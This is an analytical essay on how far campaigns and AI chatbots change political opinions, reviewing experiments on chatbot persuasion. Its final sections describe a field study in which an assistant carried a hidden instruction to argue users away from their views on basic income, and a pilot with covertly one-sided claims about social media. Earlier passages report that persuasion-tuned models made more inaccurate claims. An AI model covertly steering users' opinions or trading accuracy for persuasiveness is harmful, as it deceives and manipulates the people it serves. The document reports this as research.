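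Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, found larger effects from people whom viewers came to trust. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive video creators from August to December 2024. To keep people watching, they offered one randomly chosen group $20 for each of nine quizzes they passed on the creators' non-political videos. This group watched 11 to 15 videos per creator. By the election, their policy views had moved left by about 0.1 standard deviations, and overall the effects ranged from 0.1 to 0.2. Those who followed mainly political creators were several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris.

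This is the main recent challenge to minimal effects, though it doesn't overturn Kalla and Broockman's result. These viewers spent months with the same few creators, while a canvasser talks to a voter once. Part of the gap between the groups arose because the comparison group, who were paid to follow wholly non-political creators, became more conservative, probably from seeing more of a social media environment that leaned right that autumn. Creators who rarely mentioned politics had about as much total effect as the political ones, with far fewer political videos, and viewers rated them as more trustworthy. These results are consistent with the previous section's model of belief as a weighted average, in which trust in a source raises the limit on how far it can persuade someone.

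### Why the attentive resist and the inattentive don't hear

Zaller's receive-accept-sample model explains how a campaign can fail with two very different kinds of voter. People who follow politics closely receive most messages but reject the ones that conflict with their leanings. People who ignore politics would accept more of what they heard, but they hear little. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received. With invented figures for a message that goes against a voter's party:

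| Attention to politics | Receives it | Accepts it if received | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

The people in the middle are the most likely to change their minds. A more intense campaign would raise the 10% in the first row but barely change the 5% in the last.

In the third part of the model, sampling, Zaller assumes that people asked for an opinion average whatever considerations come to mind, rather than looking up a fixed attitude. Recent or prominent considerations come to mind more easily. A campaign can therefore shift answers just by raising an issue's salience, meaning how much attention people give it, but the shift fades as other considerations return.

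This also makes opinions based on many considerations hard to change. Someone who knows one good thing and one bad thing about a candidate, and accepts one more bad thing, goes from 50% favourable to 33%. Someone who starts with ten of each goes from 50% to 48%. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw distinguish this inertial resistance from partisan resistance, the rejection of messages that conflict with a person's party. Direct experience can add considerations, but in the model a grocery bill counts no more than a newspaper article about grocery bills.

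### Testing the rival explanations

Inattention only partly explains why campaigns change few votes. Working America's canvassers spoke to voters face to face and still had no effect on their votes on average, though people who open the door and talk may follow politics more than those who don't, so the result may not hold for inattentive voters. In the advertising experiments, nearly everyone received the message, and the effects were real but small. Chmel and colleagues' quizzes had larger effects by holding people's attention for months. Inattention therefore prevents some persuasion, though much less in the last weeks before an election.

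Another old explanation is that each side's messages cancel out the other's. Kalla and Broockman point out that their experiments avoid this problem, because an opponent doesn't know which voters the researchers randomly selected and so can't send its replies only to them. Cancelling therefore can't explain why an individual contact has no effect. The experiments don't show that a party could safely stop campaigning, because each one measures the effect of one more contact while both campaigns continue.

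Sides and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of one side advertising more than the other. They studied more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, using variation in one party's advertising lead over the other, including variation between neighboring counties in different television markets. The party that aired more advertisements gained votes. Evenly matched campaigns may therefore offset each other in the final result even though each has an effect.

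There is some evidence that party loyalty limits what campaigns can do, since campaign contact works better on ballot measures, which carry no party label. But voters also tend to know less about a ballot measure than about a presidential candidate, so the comparison can't separate loyalty from knowledge. More direct tests count against the loyalty explanation. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports an experiment with 48 messages on 24 issues, in which people responded to arguments just as much when the leader of their own party, Trump or Joe Biden, took the other side. Coppock and colleagues found no clear difference between Democrats, Republicans and independents in how they responded to advertisements.

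Loyalty may matter more when people feel under attack. The experiment in *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* made some partisans feel adversarial before they read information unfavourable to their side. These partisans dismissed the information and ended up disagreeing more, whereas calmer partisans accepted it. An election campaign is presumably closer to the hostile condition.

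The best-supported explanation is that voters already know a great deal. Sides and colleagues estimate that each airing of an advertisement has two to four times as much effect in races for governor, the House and the Senate as in presidential races, and 10 to 19 times as much in other statewide races, such as those for attorney general. Hewitt and colleagues' averages follow the same order. The rare successes in general elections also fit this explanation. In Oregon in 2008, a mailing told voters who supported abortion rights that their senator opposed those rights. It moved the vote by 3.9 points, presumably because many had not known this.

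In Coppock and colleagues' experiments, however, advertisements did slightly better in the general election than in the primaries, even though primary voters knew less about the candidates and had no party label to go by. The difference was 0.123 points on the five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.067, so it may be due to chance.

### Knowledge from news or from life

Races for different offices differ in many ways besides what voters know. Broockman and Kalla (2023) avoided this problem in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* by comparing two candidates in the same race. In 2020 voters knew much more about Trump, who had been president for almost four years, than about Biden. In four survey experiments with 113,742 participants in total, the researchers gave people messages for or against one of the candidates, or no message, and asked how they would vote.

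In Grossmann's podcast *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters* (2022), Kalla says that messages about Biden moved the vote margin by about four points, and messages about Trump by about one and a half. (One voter in a hundred switching from Trump to Biden moves the margin by two points.) Messages in favour of Biden won over Republicans, including strong Republicans, and specific messages worked better than vague ones. Party loyalty alone doesn't explain the difference between the candidates, since loyal voters should have resisted messages about both. People who read criticism of Trump on a particular subject rated him lower on that subject but hardly changed their overall choice, because what they already knew outweighed the criticism.

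Kalla warns against taking the effect sizes literally, since people answered immediately after reading the messages. Survey and field results can differ widely. Thad Kousser and colleagues tested a public information campaign on conservative voters in Texas in 2024. According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust in elections*, the campaign did not raise general confidence in elections, although similar messages had large effects in survey experiments. The difference between the Biden and Trump results is what matters here, and both sets of messages were tested under the same artificial conditions.

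The difference shows that prior knowledge limits persuasion, but not that the knowledge came from direct experience. Kalla attributes the difference to Trump having been in the media every day for four years. Some voters had also lost a job or received a relief cheque while Trump was president, but the experiments didn't separate them from people who had only watched the news. The most effective messages for Biden were about his handling of Ebola as vice president, his record of working with Republicans, and his childhood in Scranton. Hardly any reader could have checked such facts about either candidate from personal experience.

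Other results suggest that people can resist persuasion without direct experience. A governor's decisions affect the roads people drive on and the schools their children attend, yet advertisements work better in races for governor than for president. Perhaps voters don't connect the roads with the governor, or the advertisements work by introducing an unknown challenger. Still, if living under a politician gave people most of their resistance, we would expect more resistance in governors' races. The Texas campaign also failed to change beliefs about how often non-citizens vote illegally, which few people can observe for themselves. And early persuasion about candidates fades even though everyday experience hasn't contradicted it.

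A better test would compare people who know the same news but have different experiences. Researchers could send a message praising a president's tariffs to farmers who had lost export sales and to equally well-informed people who had lost nothing. If the farmers resisted the message more, news coverage alone could not explain the difference, although the farmers might also care more about the subject.

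### Two presidents on the cost of living

Food prices are closer to a case where a political message contradicts people's own experience, because almost everyone buys food. Biden and Trump both told Americans that the cost of living was improving, and neither convinced most of them.

In June 2023 Biden promoted "Bidenomics" in a Chicago speech, and over the following year he and his officials stressed that inflation was coming down. Annual inflation had fallen from 9.1% in June 2022 to 3% in June 2023. But in May 2024 a Harris poll for the Guardian found that 72% of Americans thought inflation was increasing. In exit polls that November, about two-thirds of voters rated the economy "not so good" or "poor".

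In a television interview in November 2025, Trump said that grocery prices were going down, except for beef, and he later called talk of affordability a Democratic hoax. Official figures showed grocery prices 2.7% higher in September 2025 than a year earlier. In a Washington Post, ABC News and Ipsos poll that autumn, about seven in ten Americans said they were spending more on groceries than the year before. Trump declared inflation defeated at Davos in January 2026, but polls early that year still showed most Americans unhappy with how he was handling the cost of living.

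Both presidents mixed accurate claims with false ones. Biden was right that inflation had fallen, but in May 2024 he wrongly said it had been 9%, rather than 1.4%, when he took office. Trump was right that eggs had become much cheaper since the spring, but wrong about groceries overall.

The claims also differed in how directly they conflicted with experience. Biden's claim that inflation was falling meant that prices were rising more slowly, so a shopper could accept it and still pay over a fifth more for groceries than in early 2021. Her receipts would contradict it only if she misread it as saying that prices themselves had fallen. Trump's claim that groceries were getting cheaper conflicted with what most people were paying. If the experience check was at work, people should have resisted his claim more than Biden's, but the polls can't show whether they did because they asked different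 questions in different years.

The polls also can't measure how much either president persuaded anyone, because none had a comparison group that missed the messages. Opinion might have been even worse without them. Many people may never have heard the claims, and those who did also heard opponents and journalists talking about high prices. Approval ratings are harder still to interpret because they also depend on attribution, a person's judgement of who or what caused an event. Someone can agree that inflation has slowed and still blame the president for what happened before.

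Opinions about the economy also follow party loyalty. In the University of Michigan's consumer survey, Republicans became much more positive about the economy after Trump's victory in November 2024, and Democrats became more negative. The reverse happened after Biden's victory in 2020. Both groups were buying food at prices that had barely changed in those few weeks.

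## How far AI conversations move opinions in experiments

To find out how much more persuasive a chatbot is when it can answer objections, researchers have recruited people to discuss politics with AI models and measured their opinions before and after. Most of the evidence comes from four sets of survey experiments run between August 2024 and May 2026. Because the participants had agreed to the conversations, reach could not have limited the effects, but acceptance and the experience check could have.

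### The main trials

The largest study, by Hackenburg and colleagues in Britain, also estimated how much more persuasive models become with more computing power. Its three experiments had 42,357 different participants, but some took part more than once, so the total is sometimes given as 76,977. Most participants talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political stances, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Conversations with GPT-4.5, one of the most advanced models of early 2025, moved agreement by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 6.9 points for reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

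Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message, though their experiments were smaller than those that found a benefit.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on candidates rather than policies. In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The two groups ended 2.9 points apart on a 100-point scale from Harris to Trump, adjusted for each person's starting position. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced gaps of 10.0 and 9.9 points. A referee in the published reviews of the study's manuscript,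 *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), states that about 34% of the American effect remained after 41 days.

These are gaps between groups that the chatbots pushed in opposite directions. If both groups moved equally, a ten-point gap means that each conversation moved people about five points, half as far as GPT-4.5 did in the British study. Still, voting intentions shifted too. Canadians who talked with the model supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked with the one supporting Pierre Poilievre. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research, puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

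Comparisons between separate studies can mislead because the participants and questions differ. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) therefore tested chatbots and a campaign advertisement in the same experiment. In August 2025 they asked Americans whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with one of four models raised it by 20.3. These figures measure changes in the share of people in favour, whereas the other trials measured movement in points on a scale. The chatbots' effect was about one and a half times the video's, a much smaller advantage than Vargiu and Nai's comparison suggests. The conversations also took longer than the video, with a median length of 614 words.

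The chatbots also argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, cutting support by 13.6 points. A technical fault had blanked out the matching advertisement, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a result from an earlier experiment to fit the new sample. In November 2025 they tested newer models, which always argued against the participant's existing view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over the most people (18.7 points) and xAI's Grok 4 the fewest (11.8), with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 in between.

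It was less clear whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled human. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, described the findings up to then as inconsistent. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then ran the most demanding comparison to date. Their 6,923 participants exchanged text messages with a partner without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinion on British policy questions by 13.9 points on average. Debaters who had competed at world championship level moved it 6.0 points less, although they researched their issues in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In a third experiment, professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations moved opinion by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than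 the AI.

In the final experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. They gave about 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser, and 21 pence more after talking with the AI, than people who had chatted about a neutral topic. So these conversations can affect donations as well as survey answers, though £1 is a small sum.

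Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

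### Many claims in a short time

The leading explanation for the AI's advantage is that it can supply more information. Researchers measure this as information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Suppose someone doubts that a town should build a tram line. A human advocate may remember two or three relevant facts and needs a minute or more to type each message. A model can immediately give ridership figures from several cities, the cost per passenger and a study of local shops, then do the same for the next objection.

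In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views at length before arguing, were less effective than the simple instruction to persuade. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation was strong, at 0.77, but it was estimated from only eight strategies, so the plausible range was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

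Lin and colleagues tested whether facts explain the persuasion by telling the model not to use facts or evidence. The gap between the groups fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Chen and colleagues object that banning facts may simply make a model worse at conversation. But people still moved a little without any facts, so information is not the whole explanation.

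In the 2026 trials, Hackenburg's team limited the AI's messages to about the length of the debaters' messages and made it wait about as long as they did before replying. The team also gave some debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, look at their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
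|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The coached debaters were about as persuasive as the slowed AI. The restrictions cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

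This is good evidence that the AI is more persuasive because it produces more in the time available, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people, because the restrictions changed length, speed and content together. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, which supports the information account but doesn't prove it. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't tell why more claims should help. Each one may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, perhaps without weighing any of them.

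Chen and colleagues used the same information instructions as the 2025 British study but found no overall benefit, which fits this account less well. The table shows their November 2025 results as the percentage-point change in the share of people who agreed with the chatbot.

| Model | Told simply to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
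| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Most of these differences are small relative to their margins of error. The drop for OpenAI's models is harder to dismiss because GPT-4.1 also showed a drop in the August experiment, from 17.1 points to 12.7. Chen and colleagues then had an AI model rate thousands of conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations that urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, changed minds the most, while those with many named sources and numbers changed minds no more than others did.

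That last finding may reverse cause and effect, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already changed their mind. The two teams' results on information may conflict because Hackenburg's team counted claims, while Chen's rated how prominent the sources and numbers were on a five-point scale. Newer models may also offer plenty of facts without being told to, in which case the extra instruction would mainly change their manner. The 2026 trials can't resolve the conflict, because every model in the experiments on policy opinions received the information instructions. It seems safest to conclude that making many claims usually helps, but that asking a model for facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

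### Persuasive and less accurate

Changes that made the models more persuasive in the 2025 British study also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model check 466,769 claims against the web, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% with instructions to use information and 78% with other instructions. GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older.

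The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations that their statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations. That works out to about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one across all conversations.

The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, not a cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became somewhat less accurate but no more persuasive. The trade-off can also be avoided. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made it about 5 points more accurate and left its persuasiveness almost unchanged. In 2026 some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. Vargiu and Nai report that in every country Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing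 for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

In the 2026 trials, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and just as likely to leave people feeling that they had learned a lot. The claims counted as checkable because a computer could look them up on the web, but few people have personal knowledge of, say, hospital spending in another country. The result shows that people are poor judges of claims they can't test during a fifteen-minute chat, but it is little evidence of how well they judge claims they could test against their own lives.

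### Is there a ceiling?

The trials varied the skill and the quantity of persuasion in several ways, and some show more sign of saturation than others.

Model size comes closest to a proper test of whether persuasion levels off, because the models in the 2025 British study spanned more than four orders of magnitude in training computation. Persuasion rose by about 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a flexible curve that could have bent towards a plateau predicted the results no better than a straight line, so there was no visible ceiling within this range. Among the commercial models alone, however, the gain was only 0.3 points per tenfold increase, with a range from minus 1.2 to plus 1.9. Size may stop mattering for the best models, or differences in how companies finish their models may obscure its effect.

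General ability is not a good guide to how persuasive a model is either. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported that the model scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. But Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Personalization increased persuasion even less than model size did. Giving the models a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, politics and education, added 0.4 points to a base of 8.5. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had found no detectable gain with GPT-4. In Poland, Lin and colleagues' model was about as persuasive without personalized arguments as with them. If people differed greatly in what persuades them, personalization should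 have helped more.

Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior, made a larger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This increased the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

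The same method gained only 0.6 points for the leading commercial models, which started from 9.8. A ceiling on persuasion would produce this pattern, since weak persuaders could catch up but strong ones could not improve much. But the gain may instead have been small because the 12 replies the commercial models drafted were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

The ceiling must be above 10 points, because the 500 conversations with the highest expected effect moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Someone who starts at 85 out of 100 can rise by only 15 points, however good the arguments, so an average that includes people who already agree will level off sooner than the average among those who don't.

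Human persuaders showed clearer signs of nearing a limit. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuasiveness varied within each human group by a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Coaching improved the debaters' results by about two points, which brought them level with the slowed AI. At 55 words every minute and a half, it may not be possible to change a stranger's opinion much more than that.

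Adding more claims increased the effect, but with diminishing returns. The slowed AI made 12 claims and moved people a little under 10 points, while the unrestricted AI made 37 and moved them about 14. Tripling the number of claims raised the effect by less than half. If the pattern is logarithmic, as the researchers' chart assumes, these figures imply about 2.6 points for each doubling, so 74 claims would move opinion between 16 and 17 points. But people would have to read those claims, and participants already received messages of nearly 300 words at a time in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. People may stop paying attention while further claims could still persuade them, in which case the limit would be exposure rather than resistance to the message.

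None of these experiments tested what happens when a chatbot makes the same case to someone repeatedly. Many participants took part several times, but usually on different issues. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work. It matters a great deal for mass persuasion, because an effect that shrinks by 85% within a year could either build up with repetition or keep fading.

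### Does experience explain the differences between issues?

People knew some of the choices in Lin and colleagues' experiments much better than others. One experiment, with 501 participants in Massachusetts, concerned a 2024 ballot measure to legalize psychedelic substances. Unlike in the other experiments, strong opponents of the measure heard only arguments in favour and strong supporters heard only arguments against, with a control group for each. Everyone in between heard one side or the other.

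| Choice | Groups compared | Difference on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| US president | Pro-Harris and pro-Trump AI | 2.9 |
| Canadian election | Pro-Carney and pro-Poilievre AI | 10.0 |
| Polish president | AI for each of the two main candidates | 9.9 |
| Psychedelics, people in between | AI for and against | 22.7 |
| Psychedelics, strong opponents | AI in favour and control | 14.8 |
| Psychedelics, strong supporters | AI against and control | 5.6 |

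To compare these rows, we have to halve the gaps between people who talked to opposing chatbots. After that adjustment, a conversation moved people about 1.5 points on the American candidates, 5 points on the Canadian and Polish ones, and 11 points on psychedelics among those without a strong view. The psychedelics figures are uncertain, since only 99 strong opponents took part and the plausible range for their shift is 6 to 24 points.

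The experience check would predict this order. Americans had lived through four years of Trump's presidency and most of a term with Harris as vice president. Carney had been prime minister for only weeks when Canadians voted. Most people in Massachusetts had presumably never taken psychedelics or lived anywhere that allowed their sale.

Several other factors would produce the same order. Americans had read and heard far more about Trump and Harris than most voters ever learn about a ballot measure, and Broockman and Kalla's experiments had shown that this kind of knowledge reduces persuasion. American opinions were also firmer from the start. In Lin and colleagues' models, people's starting preferences and the chatbot they talked to account for 94% of the variation in final preferences in the United States, but only 79% to 80% in Canada and Poland. Almost all of this is due to starting preferences.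 Finally, the ballot measure had no candidates for voters to be loyal to.

The topics of conversation also differed between countries. Most conversations in Canada and Poland were about the policy issue that mattered most to the participant, while half of those in the United States were about the candidates' personal qualities, which worked less well. Lin and colleagues' estimates imply a gap of about 3.8 points when the American conversations were about policy and 2.0 when they were about personality, so topic explains only a small part of the difference between countries. The samples may also have differed in their trust in AI, which was the best predictor of who moved most in Canada.

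Results from Canada and Poland count mildly against the idea that direct experience strongly limits AI persuasion. Conversations there about the issue each person cared about most produced gaps of ten points. People often have direct experience of that issue, and a referee of the study suggested that they might hold especially firm opinions on it. Lin and colleagues found that the effect varied with the issue chosen, but this variation can't show how experience affects persuasion, because people chose their own issues and some groups had as few as 30 members.

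In the psychedelics experiment, the chatbots changed opinions about legalizing psychedelics and drugs in general, but not about legalizing cannabis, which people in Massachusetts can buy in shops. Familiarity may have protected opinions about cannabis, but they may also have stayed the same because the chatbots were not arguing about it.

Chen and colleagues tested two issues that allow a similar comparison. Many Americans have worked for a low hourly wage, but few have dealt with tuition rules for immigrants without legal status. In the November experiment, where the chatbots argued both for and against each policy, all four models did slightly better on tuition, by 1 to 3 points. The margins of error on the tuition results were several times larger than that, so the experiment can't show whether the difference was real.

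These comparisons lack a measure of experience. In the 2025 British study, the personal details available to the models included participants' education, party, political knowledge, and confidence in their opinion. Lin and colleagues looked for differences by age, income, religious belief, interest in politics, and many other traits. Neither list includes whether a person had lived with the problem under discussion. Chen and colleagues' main results do not separate people who had earned the minimum wage from those who hadn't. Political knowledge and confidence are poor substitutes for experience, because people can get both from the news.

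The British study covered suitable topics, including household issues (the cost of living and inflation, mortgage rates, and strikes over public sector pay) and more distant ones (foreign policy and national security). Comparing the effects on the two groups would be a start, though firmer prior opinions could again explain any difference. On mortgage rates, a better test would compare people whose payments had just gone up with people who owned their homes outright.

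If daily life corrects what a chatbot has told people, their opinions should drift back faster on issues they encounter every week than on other issues. The follow-ups show only that opinions drifted back on average, which could also have happened because people forgot the arguments or heard better ones from the other side. The human persuaders' effects faded at least as much as the chatbots' did.

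A more basic reason these trials reveal little about the experience check is that the chatbots argued for policies and candidates, and such arguments seldom contradict what the listener has lived through. A worker on $7.25 an hour knows how far the money goes, but not how many employers would cut jobs if the minimum wage doubled.

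## How much AI persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to discuss a political question with a chatbot, but outside a survey, people would have to want that conversation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the largest British trial, leaves open whether people would voluntarily have the long, information-heavy discussions that were most persuasive. Better evidence arrived in late 2026, mostly from one large field experiment and the American midterm elections.

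### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez and colleagues built an AI assistant much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to recruit users. People who already used another assistant could transfer their preferences. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning trips so that they would get used to the platform. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

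The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. The assistant was to add just a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. Another 1,106 people used the assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but those who took the final survey had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

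The researchers chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Few Americans have thought much about it, politicians from both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and many everyday topics lead to it.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
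| Shift in a yes-or-no ballot, percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Median words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The interval around the hidden effect runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations, and none of the seven interim weekly surveys detected an effect.

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to come across basic income at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had seen at least one mention. Reaching that share at the earlier pace would have taken another 11 weeks. Arguments for basic income were also easier to work naturally into a conversation than arguments against it, so people the assistant was steering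 towards basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations mentioning it, compared with 1.8 for those it was steering away.

### Why the effect was so small

A mention isn't always an argument, since the assistant sometimes hedged. The researchers therefore counted people as exposed if the assistant had argued its assigned side to them at least once. The hidden instruction raised the share of exposed people by 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey. If it affected only people who met the argument, the whole average effect must have come from them:

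0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067

The researchers' own figure is 0.068, presumably because they did not round first. Now suppose the exposed people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation. The average effect would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18

which is about five times what the researchers observed. So rarity explains only part of the gap. The open conversation had between ten and eleven times the effect of the hidden persuasion. Halving the audience accounts for a factor of about two, and the weaker effect on people who did meet the argument accounts for a factor of about five. That second estimate is rough, since the interval around 0.068 runs from zero to 0.136, but even its upper end is far below 0.36.

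The models could persuade people in a separate test, where one open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, the alternative. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief remark in a conversation about something else is a much weaker message than a sustained argument, and the word counts in the table are consistent with this.

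Fading of the effect over time probably contributed too. People in the open conversation answered the questions immediately, whereas someone in the hidden-persuasion group might have last read about basic income a month earlier. Among people who had a suitable opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on the exposed was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Widening the window to a week lowered the estimate to 0.087. These groups depend on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison is not randomized.

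The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would get to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not move visibly further. However, if the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups should have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations. The interval for a one-standard-deviation difference in predicted openings runs from −0.045 to 0.038, which is wide enough to include an increase that small. The experiment does rule out the more worrying possibility that each extra remark moves people as much as a full conversation.

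The effect of the open conversation showed that opinions on basic income were still very easy to change in late September, so saturation does not explain the flat result either.

Direct experience can't explain the small effect of 0.034 standard deviations either, because hardly anyone has lived under a universal basic income. A lack of attention can therefore limit persuasion even when experience plays no part. If the same hidden instruction had been used to claim that food prices were falling, and opinions had moved just as little, that result alone wouldn't show that people's experience of shopping had limited the effect.

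### A pilot on something people live with

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested their platform using social media as the topic. They randomly assigned the assistants of 4,423 users a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account, and paid people to discuss the topic. The one-sided assistant moved a five-question index by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the hidden persuasion about basic income. So a covert instruction can persuade people when something other than the assistant brings the subject up. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, by the end of September.

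The results for individual questions are more relevant to the hypothesis. The assistant lowered agreement that scientists consider social media harmful by 0.19 standard deviations, and agreement that overuse harms young people by 0.18. It barely changed agreement that social media helps people stay connected to friends and family, which most users can judge from their own lives (0.05, within the margin of error). The effect on the belief about scientists also lasted best, at about 0.1 until the week before the final survey.

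We would expect this result if experience protects some beliefs and leaves others open. But it comes from only five questions in a pilot that the researchers did not preregister. Most people may already have agreed that social media keeps them in touch with friends, leaving little room for the assistant to increase agreement. An assistant told to cite favourable research will also have more to say about what scientists think.

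### What users noticed

Even this restrained persuasion put people off the assistant. Compared with people whose assistant had no hidden instruction, those in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely to agree that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 for each). These effects were about three times as large as the instruction's effect on people's views about basic income.

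Participants' trust in the platform and the number of messages they sent did not detectably change. But the researchers paid them to hold ten conversations a week, which ordinary companies don't do. Open persuasion was far more noticeable. In the single conversation, people rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than others rated a chatbot that talked about autumn.

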